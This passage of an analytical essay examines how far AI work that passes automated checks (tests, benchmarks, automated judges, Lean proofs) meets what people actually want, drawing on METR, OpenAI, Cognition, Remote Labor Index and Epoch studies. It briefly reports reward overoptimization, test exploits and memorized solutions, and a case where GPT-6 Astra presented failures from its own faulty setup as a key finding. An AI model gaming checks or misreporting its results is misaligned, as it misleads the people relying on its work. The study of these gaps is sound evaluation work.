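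*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls a case "benign" if the correlation between measure and goal shrinks towards zero among the very highest scores, while the goal's expected value keeps rising with the score. The measure becomes worse at ranking the top candidates, but it is still worth using. The normal model is benign whenever *rs* is above −1. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Taller players tend to be better, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best.

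The normal distribution is a favourable assumption, though, because it makes extreme values rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) consider a gap between measure and goal that has a heavier tail, which makes huge errors much more common. The highest scores then come mostly from errors, and within that group value can even fall as the score rises. They estimate that selecting more strictly than the top 49% can be counterproductive even when measure and goal have an overall correlation of 0.9.

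Exploits in a test suite, such as looking up the solutions, can produce errors like that. Experiments have also found reversals. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) trained language models against an imperfect scoring model and tracked a second score standing in for the true goal. The second score eventually fell, whereas independent normal errors would only have slowed its rise. Where an exploit causes the reversal, the check is faulty, and a better check would prevent it. A silent check can cause losses without any exploits, but in the normal model these are mostly missed gains.

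### From direction to size

The theory therefore supports a weaker conclusion than Strathern's sentence suggests. An imperfect check usually helps. Holmstrom and Milgrom were writing about human workers, who work under imperfect checks all the time, and firms get by with sales figures and exam results that leave out much of what they want.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that no contract covers everything, but human workers fill the gaps with their community's norms and weigh the consequences of doing something others would consider wrong. It also argues that developers will have to build this ability into AI. Language models have picked up many norms from human writing, so the difference between people and AI may be smaller now than it was in 2018. A programmer who had heard about the auditors might have asked whether the export should be a monthly summary, and a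 model could ask that too.

People can also widen the check, as commercial builders do when they monitor quality alongside the completion date. Wang and Huang expect this to get harder as AI systems get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of quality it covers shrinks towards zero. But that share gives every dimension of quality equal weight, and if a few dimensions account for most of the value, a check that covers those few may be enough. Widening the check helps least in judging the work's worth, because the evidence for that comes so late.

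Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. Work could be divided this way between AI and people, but only if the tasks can be done separately. Two teachers can teach basic skills and higher-order thinking at different hours, but a program's correctness and maintainability are hard to split between workers because both depend on the same lines of code.

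*Some Simple Economics of AGI* takes the critics' argument furthest. It describes a "Hollow Economy" in which AI output meets measurable proxies but violates people's intentions, so nominal output soars while its usefulness collapses. In the selection example, that would require an *rs* well below −1 across much of the economy. The theory allows this outcome but gives no reason to expect it.

The models predict that whatever a check leaves out will tend to get too little effort, and that choosing by the check will miss some of the available value. They can't predict the size of either effect, because *r*, *s* and *λ* differ for every kind of work. To estimate them, someone has to judge passing results on what the check left out, as software maintainers do when they reject code that passed its tests.

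## Code that passes its tests but is not accepted

Few fields have automatic checks as good as software's, so code is a good place to measure how often work that passes a check is still not acceptable. For a study published in March 2026, METR took code that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, and asked maintainers of some of those projects whether they would accept it.

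Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, but its *maintainers* decide whether to merge it into the official code. Each SWE-bench problem starts from an issue, such as a bug report, that a merged change fixed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests used to check a model's solution. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The second passes on the old code and must still pass afterwards, to show that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model is given the issue and the old code but not the tests.

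### Four maintainers and 296 changes

METR recruited four maintainers: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the benchmark's issues. The changes came from five models, dating from mid-2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to late 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5). The maintainers either accepted a change or asked for revisions and gave their main reason. METR did not tell them who had written which change.

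Maintainers can be picky, and they disagree with each other. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The reviewers accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so they didn't think the ones they rejected were bad.

METR therefore divides every acceptance rate by 0.68. If 34% of a model's attempts are accepted, its adjusted rate is 50%, meaning its code is accepted half as often as the human code. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human changes passed the tests. A model's attempt counts as accepted only if it passes the tests and a maintainer would merge it.

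On average, test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7, so sampling error could plausibly move the gap by about 5 points either way. Without the adjustment, which divides acceptance rates by 0.68, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the AI changes that passed, compared with 68% of the human ones, so the AI rate was about 58% of the human rate. METR summarizes the result slightly more harshly, saying that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing changes even after the adjustment.

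The adjustment is the least certain part of the calculation. METR's standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which is based on only 47 changes. The true rate could easily be between 55% and 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The reviewers may also have recognised some of the human changes, since these were already in their projects. If that made them more lenient, the 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

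The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest changes, so we can't tell from the data whether pytest has unusual requirements or an unusually strict maintainer.

### From untidy code to bugs

METR sorted the rejections by severity. The mildest were for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Other changes fixed the issue but broke code elsewhere. In the worst cases, the change did not fix the issue or had bugs of its own.

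The check was faulty if it passed a change that didn't fix the issue or broke something else. Passing untidy code shows only that the check was limited, because two programs can behave identically even if one is much harder to maintain. The 24 points include both kinds of rejection.

The reasons maintainers rejected passing code varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't fix the issue. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's changes only slightly more often than 3.7 Sonnet's, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote considerably lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

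Maintainers might reject good work over minor flaws, so METR also applied a lower standard. It counted a change that passed the tests as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard. The models' scores were still only about half of their test scores, so many of the rejected changes needed more than minor fixes.

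### A gap that grows in points but not in proportion

The trend also matters to forecasters, because rising test scores would mean less and less if acceptance kept falling further behind. METR found that adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. This result is weak because it misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and largely disappears when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release, which excludes GPT-5. The table gives METR's estimates, with standard errors in brackets. The gaps use the adjusted acceptance rate except in the second row.

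| Changes compared | Average gap (points) | Yearly growth of the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Leading models only | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

Even a real trend of this size would not show that models were getting worse at meeting maintainers' standards. Suppose maintainers always accept 58% of the code that passes tests, and the pass rate rises from 40% to 70%. The acceptance rate then rises from about 23% to 41%, and the gap between the two rates grows from 17 points to 29, though the quality of passing code has not changed.

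METR's figures look much like this. The first two rows of the table imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance by about 18. Acceptance therefore grew about 66% as fast as test scores, while averaging 58% of their level. If anything, the share of passing changes that maintainers accepted was rising, though there are too few models to be sure. The data suggest that a forecaster should multiply test scores by some fraction instead of assuming that acceptance will stall.

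The fraction matters more when someone converts scores into time horizons. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, but only about 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers' approval. Success falls slowly as these tasks get longer, so a moderate drop in the success rate shortens the horizon a lot. METR is confident that the tests overstate the horizon by a lot, but not about the exact lengths, because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of durations. It draws no conclusion about how fast the two horizons are growing.

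### One attempt and no feedback

The models had one attempt at each issue, without feedback. A human contributor would normally read the maintainer's comments and send a revised version. METR says better prompting and feedback could probably resolve many of the complaints, and it does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old.

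A 24-point gap in first attempts could therefore mean very little extra work or a great deal. If the maintainer writes "please follow our naming rules" and the next version is fine, she has lost two minutes. If she has to discover for herself that the change breaks something in another file, checking it may take longer than writing the fix. METR suggests a follow-up study that would measure how long AI agents and people take to reach a finished change, which would be more informative about automation than an acceptance rate.

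The review was somewhat artificial. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic tests and style checks, though METR told them that the changes had passed a grader. They also didn't count missing tests against a change, though real projects usually require them, and this made acceptance easier for the models. The issues were old and small. The human fixes for METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, far less than the months-long projects that impressed Greenblatt. Larger changes leave more design decisions to the programmer, so the gap between passing tests and being accepted could be wider for them, but METR's data don't cover such changes.

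### Tests that turn down correct code

Tests can also reject good work, so a score can understate what a model can do. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had created in 2024. It chose the ones that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the problem description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

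In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to make pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of code, take account of Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a programmer who solved the problem with a function of any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention. One description mentioned a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

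These percentages apply to the problems that were hard for o3. Across the whole benchmark, at least 16% of the problems (82 of 500) are flawed. A model with no prior knowledge of the problems would therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. But OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter name that the issue did not specify, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes.

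METR's study assumes that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests, so its gap is too large if the tests rejected valid changes. METR checked 31 failing changes, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where this had happened. But it did not pick those changes at random, and OpenAI's audit suggests the problem is more common. Suppose 16% of the issues in METR's sample had such tests, and models solved all of them but got no credit. If maintainers had accepted those solutions at the same 58% rate, acceptance would have been about 9 points higher, and the gap would still be about 15 points.

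OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. This time, the errors clearly ran in both directions. Some tests were too strict, but human reviewers said the main problem with 9.4% of the tasks was that the tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. Leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, whether through lax tests, lucky guesses or memorized solutions.

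The flaws arise because these benchmarks reuse tests from merged code changes. Programmers write those tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers, and not to judge every other way of solving the problem. The tests therefore depend on decisions that were not included in the model's instructions. OpenAI advises developers to build benchmarks from scratch, with experienced programmers writing the tasks.

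### Grading for what maintainers want

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark to measure whether a maintainer would merge a model's change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, from June, which had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks and the criteria for judging solutions. The instructions are short, so the model has to work out the rest from the code and the project's guidelines, as a new contributor would.

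Some criteria are *blockers*, meaning that a maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed one. The others cover qualities such as readability, which usually wouldn't prevent a merge. A change that fails any blocker scores 0, and any other change gets a score based on the criteria it meets, weighted by importance.

Ordinary tests check whether the code works, and further checks cover what tests normally miss:

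- The grader runs the model's own tests on the old, broken code. They have to fail there, because a test that passes on broken code can't detect the bug.
- Limits on which files the model may touch, and on how many lines it may change, catch unnecessary rewriting.
- A language model compares the code with the maintainer's written standards for style and design.
- On open-ended tasks, another model adapts the tests to the names and structure of the solution. This would avoid the `get_annotation` problem.

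In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and use it for every warning in the program. For warnings that run to several lines, it used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way. But if a programmer later redirects `LOG_WARNING` to a file, the first line of each warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. The maintainer had made this flaw a blocker, so the code scored 0 even though it worked.

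Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, keeps most of this method but sets larger tasks with 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a careful programmer would infer from the request and the code. For example, if the instructions point out a bug and similar code has the same bug, the model should fix both. Models' scores are further apart on the new version. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, while the open-weight Kimi K3 dropped from 44.2% to 17.7%. Because the tasks also became larger and more varied, unwritten requirements may explain only part of the drop.

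Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest in Anthropic's November comparison, at 49.1%, according to Franzen (2026), *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%, though Carbon ran at a lower effort setting. The 49.1% is a score, not an acceptance rate. No change can score more than 100%, so Fable must have cleared every blocker in at least 49.1% of its attempts. If those changes met 85% of the weighted criteria on average, Fable cleared every blocker in about 58% of its attempts.

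Fable scored lower at its maximum effort setting than at the setting just below it, even though the maximum cost $44.70 per task, compared with $6.72 at "high". A model can rerun visible tests until they pass, but it has to infer unwritten preferences, and thinking for longer may not reveal them.

The score can't be compared with METR's acceptance rates, because FrontierCode's tasks are harder and its authors chose them partly to challenge current models. Scores on the benchmark have risen quickly, though. In June, the best model scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks of the first version. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says the next version's main set also contains the 100 hardest tasks, and by October the best score on that set was 54.6%. Part of the rise may come from the revision, but models seem to be getting better at what maintainers ask for.

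This supports the defenders' reply that people can widen a check until it covers more of what they want, but doing so takes a lot of work. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, so the first version took over 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. After that, grading another attempt takes little effort. A developer can justify this work for a benchmark or a training set, but no company would spend a week writing criteria for an ordinary ticket. So fit will become easy to check in everyday work only if what models learn from such tasks carries over to requests for which nobody has written criteria.

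FrontierCode is also still a proxy. No maintainer reads each answer. Its makers claim that any change meeting the criteria would be approved, and they base this on the care they took in writing the criteria. METR's reviewers rejected almost a third of the changes that their own projects had merged, so a second maintainer might well disagree with some of the blockers. Cognition also has a commercial interest, because it trains its own coding model, SWE-2. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the model's score of 50.0% on version 1.1. SWE-2 scored only 23.9% on version 2.0, so that version at least did not make the model look good.

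### The issues people had already chosen

Someone had reported each problem in METR's sample, and the maintainers had cared enough to merge a fix. The benchmark leaves out requests that maintainers declined and problems that nobody had reported. A model that had to choose its own work would face these too, and METR's study doesn't measure how well it would choose. FrontierCode doesn't either, because maintainers picked its tasks.

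A maintainer's approval is only partial evidence even of fit, because maintainers care about keeping the code in good order, and the person who reported the issue may want something else. A maintainer of the accounting program could have found the export button's code tidy and well tested, and merged it without knowing about the auditors. None of these studies tracked whether users benefited from the changes, and software companies release many features that turn out to make no difference.

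METR's 58% happens to be close to the made-up 60% for fit in the earlier example of 100 passing results. Its data can't replace the made-up shares for problem choice and use.

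## How AI does when real work is judged by professional standards

Automated tests cannot judge most of the work freelancers deliver, such as floor plans, edited videos and logos. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) therefore used human judges in *Remote Labor Index*. They gave AI agents the briefs for 240 projects that professionals had already completed, and the judges compared the agents' work with the professionals'. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built the index with the data company Scale AI.

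Most of the projects come from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, where the researchers paid experienced freelancers an average of $41 for each sample of past work. Each project consists of the brief, the files needed for the job, and the work the freelancer delivered. One client, for example, wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut, plus photorealistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours.

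Three people compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the majority decides. The AI succeeds if its work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the AI succeeds. The researchers first tried scoring each project against a list of requirements, but found that work could meet them and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design.

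When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Clients had paid $143,991 for all the projects, and the ones Manus completed accounted for $1,720 of that, or 1.2%.

The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they judged carefully. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of the work would also agree about 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. However, the researchers audited every piece of AI work that the judges had accepted, so careless judging probably doesn't explain the low scores.

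### Short videos and changing houses

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults that judges described in roughly 400 evaluations. About 46% of the AI's submissions were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupted or unusable files, and 15% were inconsistent, such as a house that looked different in each picture. Some submissions had more than one fault.

Many of these failures are weak evidence of a gap between passing a check and having value, because the work would have failed even a simple check. One agent delivered 8 seconds of video instead of 8 minutes, which a program could detect from the file's length. Between 36% and 53% of the submissions were incomplete or had corrupted files, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Some web games come closer to showing the gap, because they worked but their graphics were not good enough for a professional product.

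The few successes were mostly in audio and images, such as logos and sound effects for a retro video game. Agents also did well at writing reports and coding interactive charts.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The rate rose slowly at first. Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 4.2%. Then, in mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

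Some of the rise comes from giving agents more time, software and feedback. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software the work required. By mid-2026, agents had up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent also criticised each piece of work, and the first revised it until the second approved it or the money ran out.

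The models must also have improved a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the researchers extended the time limit and installed more software. The three models from mid-2026 all worked under the newer conditions, yet Fable 5's rate was two and a half times GPT-5.5's. However, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50, which the Center for AI Safety says it needed because its tokens cost more.

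A rate of 100% may also be too high a standard. METR's maintainers rejected some human code that their projects had already merged, and a second freelancer wouldn't always match the first. If a second freelancer succeeded on 80% of the projects, Fable 5.2's rate would be just over half the human rate. The index doesn't compare a second freelancer's work with the first's.

AI's success rate on the freelance projects stayed flat or rose slightly as the time they took people increased, whereas on METR's software tasks it fell. In mid-2026, the models still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. We therefore can't use a time horizon measured on software to predict which freelance projects AI will be able to do next.

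### An automated judge

Human judging is slow, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both pieces of work and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The Center adjusted the judge's threshold on four older models until its overall acceptance rate roughly matched the human judges' 3.3%, then used the judge on two newer models.

| Model | Accepted by human judges | Accepted by the automated judge |
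|---|---|---|
| Four older models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The human judges agreed with at most 35% of the automated judge's acceptances for GPT-5.5 and 44% for Opus 4.8, even assuming it accepted everything they did. METR's maintainers accepted a similar share of the code that passed the tests. But unlike a test suite, the automated judge was supposed to assess the same thing as the people, so its mistakes make it faulty, not just limited.

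In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and produce photorealistic pictures of it. The picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator instead of from its 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software, which AI agents are still bad at using. Older agents seldom produced work good enough to raise this problem.

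The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. But it found that acceptance rose about sixfold from the older models to the newer ones, while the human judges found that it only roughly doubled. A developer who relied on the automated judge would have picked the right model but badly overestimated the progress.

### Epoch's tests on its own work

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks taken from its own staff's regular work (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without help.

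In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch staff graded the models' work by hand against the standards they apply to each other. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%, and no model could reliably meet Epoch's standards.

One of the research tasks shows why a model can score 65% without producing anything Epoch could use. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models and decide how many tokens, or pieces of text, each could produce before being cut off. It set the limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

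An automatic check might confirm that the experiment ran and that the report contained a finding based on the data. Epoch's graders asked what the finding meant, and it turned out to reflect a mistake in the setup. They grade against a list of items, so a model can earn credit for the easier ones, such as suggesting a promising direction, even if the experiment is useless.

In a graphic design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style but drew a cluttered chart with too much information. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

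In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

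This last fault makes the others harder to fix. Greenblatt attributed AI's strength in software to a model's ability to test its code and repair what fails. If a model can't tell that a colleague's report is better than its own, more revision may not improve its report much.

The result that no model met the standard slightly understates how well AI can do Epoch's work. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch drops tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always make AI look worse at Epoch's work than it is.

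### Equal on benchmarks, 17 points apart at work

Epoch also combines many benchmark results into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart reported the October scores, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 scored a record 174. The table compares the index with the average score on Epoch's own tasks.

| Model | Month tested on Epoch's tasks | Capabilities index | Average on Epoch's tasks |
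|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | about 174 | 65% |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's new models both scored higher on the index than their predecessors. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model also gained 17 points on Epoch's work, while OpenAI's gained none. Someone who saw only the index would have expected the two November models to be about equally useful to Epoch.

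The evidence for this is limited because each model made one attempt at only a few tasks. A different set of tasks can also reverse the ranking. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards", which may be true in some industries but wasn't true at Epoch. A buyer would do better to test both models on a sample of their own work than to rely on either ranking.

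### Why benchmarks run ahead of economic effect

Models keep beating people on new benchmarks, but AI's effect on the economy seems to be growing more slowly. Hong and colleagues give three reasons for this gap. Benchmarks are often designed to compare new models with old ones, not with people. Developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on a benchmark. And benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade.

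Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares choosing tasks that are easy to test to searching under a streetlight. Researchers want to test every new model quickly and automatically, so they choose tidy tasks with clear answers, although much real work is messier. The essay's main example is OpenAI's GDPval, a set of tasks that experts devised to represent 44 occupations. By February 2026, AI had matched or beaten professionals on 74% of these tasks, with little visible effect on the economy.

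GDPval doesn't fit the streetlight explanation very well, because experts compare the AI's work with a professional's by hand, much as they do for the Remote Labor Index. The best score on the Remote Labor Index at that time was 4%, 70 points lower than on GDPval. The difference must come mostly from the tasks. GDPval's tasks are mainly research and writing and take people about seven hours on average, while the index's tasks are mostly visual or audio work and average 29 hours.

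Brand and Burnham emphasise that both benchmarks provide all the necessary information in the instructions and leave out work such as finding the right file among hundreds, asking the client what she meant, and following company policy. A high score would therefore mean that people could delegate more tasks and would then spend more of their time planning and checking the results, but not that AI could take over whole jobs.

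Hong and colleagues also point out that work that is 65% right is unacceptable, because a person has to find and fix every mistake. Suppose a report must meet 20 requirements to be acceptable, and a model meets each of them independently with the same probability. At 65% per requirement, the model almost never produces an acceptable report. The share of acceptable reports rises to about 2% at 82% per requirement, 36% at 95%, and 67% at 98%. A model's average score could therefore rise for years with almost no effect on how much work people give it, and then a few more points could make a large difference.

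Real requirements aren't independent or equally hard, so the change will probably be less sudden than in the example. But the example shows how accurate benchmark scores could rise faster than economic effects, and why a small effect so far is weak evidence that the effect will stay small.

### How soon the gap could close

The freelance results give the best reason to expect the gap to close soon. In October 2025, the best agent had one success for every 39 failures. By November 2026, it had about seven successes for every ten failures, so the odds of success had risen 27-fold. A 90% automation rate means nine successes for every failure, which would require another 13-fold rise. At the same pace, that would take about ten months.

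This extrapolation is rough because agents can't gain twice from the same improvements in time limits and software, and the last projects may be the hardest. Epoch's February essay forecast slower progress on three tasks from its author's own job. It gave AI an even chance of building a complex interactive economic model by late 2027, of moving an article from Google Docs to two websites by mid-2028, and of writing a good newsletter article by around the start of 2029.

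For the newsletter article, the author gave Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments over two rounds of feedback. The revisions fixed some faults and introduced others, and he decided he would rather rewrite the article from scratch. Feedback worked better nine months later, when the business professor Ethan Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate, as a website, a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes the first version as accurate and joyless, and the next as a children's game. Mollick had to point out both problems, but the model then fixed each in minutes. He couldn't always tell whether the model lacked taste or he had failed to say what he wanted.

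These are two anecdotes about different tasks, but they suggest that correcting a model's work takes less effort than it used to, even where the first attempt is still wrong. A client who has to explain what is wrong with two drafts still saves months of work, though she needs to know what a good result looks like.

The gap on self-contained projects seems likely to shrink a lot within a year or two. But the 17-point difference between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that benchmark scores aren't a reliable guide to when it will close for a particular kind of work.

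Judging by hand is a check that covers more of what people want than a test suite does, but it is slow. Each judge in the original freelance study spent an average of 11.4 minutes per project, so three judges needed about 137 hours in total to grade one agent on all 240 projects. Training on those projects with 1,000 attempts at each would take about 137,000 hours of judging. Wei's conditions require a check that takes seconds, and the automated judge that might have met them accepted too much work.

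Human judges can also miss things in an 11-minute review. Mazeika and colleagues expect judges to agree less as AI's work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced judges and giving them more time. The judges also stand in for the client, who may have wanted something that isn't in the brief. Epoch's graders have an advantage because they would use the work themselves.

Someone had already decided that nearly all of this work was worth doing. Clients had paid for most of the freelance projects, and Epoch's tasks were part of its normal work. The freelance index also leaves out work whose results clients can judge only later, such as improving a website's search ranking.

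Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to choose and launch a business that would make at least $20,000 a year. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment sellers covering planned park and water projects before bidding opened. He thought the plan would have been impressive from a team of his MBA students. But he stopped at a demonstration, so nobody found out whether any sellers would pay for the newsletter.

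## What a correct proof is worth to mathematics

When AI work turns out to be useless, it can be hard to tell whether the check let through a bad solution or nobody needed the problem solved. Mathematics comes closest to ruling out a bad solution, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Once a proof has passed, the main question left is what it is worth.

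The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how certain a pass can be. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed, and it states that all the zeros except some easily located ones have real part ½. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain them. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

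1. Experts had carefully vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem he proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers had accepted the proof. For two of these checkers, there is also a formal proof that nothing false can get through, provided set theory itself is sound.

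*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independently written checker took only about 28 minutes to check the full exported proof.

The bad FrodoKEM code passed its proofs because its specification didn't express what people meant. The vetting of the statement and the comparison with Mathlib guard against this fault. Mathematicians had also agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis says long before anyone wrote it in Lean. The pass therefore shows both that the proof is correct and that it proves what people wanted proved.

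### Tao's five goals

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had already asked what mathematicians would gain from such a proof. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), he asks readers to assume that AI will soon be able to do a reasonable share of research-level mathematics. He then tries to write down mathematicians' goal in solving problems. Each time he finds a way to meet the stated goal and still be disappointed, he adds to it.

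Tao begins with the goal of solving as many unsolved problems as possible. Anyone who pursued only this goal would get many wrong solutions. Mathematicians with a public email address already receive a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. So Tao adds that people must verify the solutions.

A proof may be verified without anyone understanding it, including the people who prompted the model. Tao warned of this in August, three months before Alpöge released his proof. Tao's third version of the goal therefore requires authors to communicate the result clearly. He finds AI-written mathematics almost flawless in spelling and formatting, but says it often dwells on trivial steps and hurries through the new ones. It also tends to leave out how the result relates to earlier work.

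Tao expects AI to get much better at writing, but he thinks a proof can also be too polished. A human author who struggled with a step usually leaves a trace, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which shows readers where to slow down. If every step looks equally simple, the text becomes "easy to read and hard to learn from". As a young man, Tao covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain in frustrated notes. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and later he sought them out.

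Even a well-explained proof contributes little if other mathematicians don't take it up, so the fourth version requires them to digest and accept it. Editors and referees do much of this work, slowly and largely without credit, and authors can't do it for them. Tao can imagine software that flags missing references or incoherent writing, but he doesn't believe it can replace human referees.

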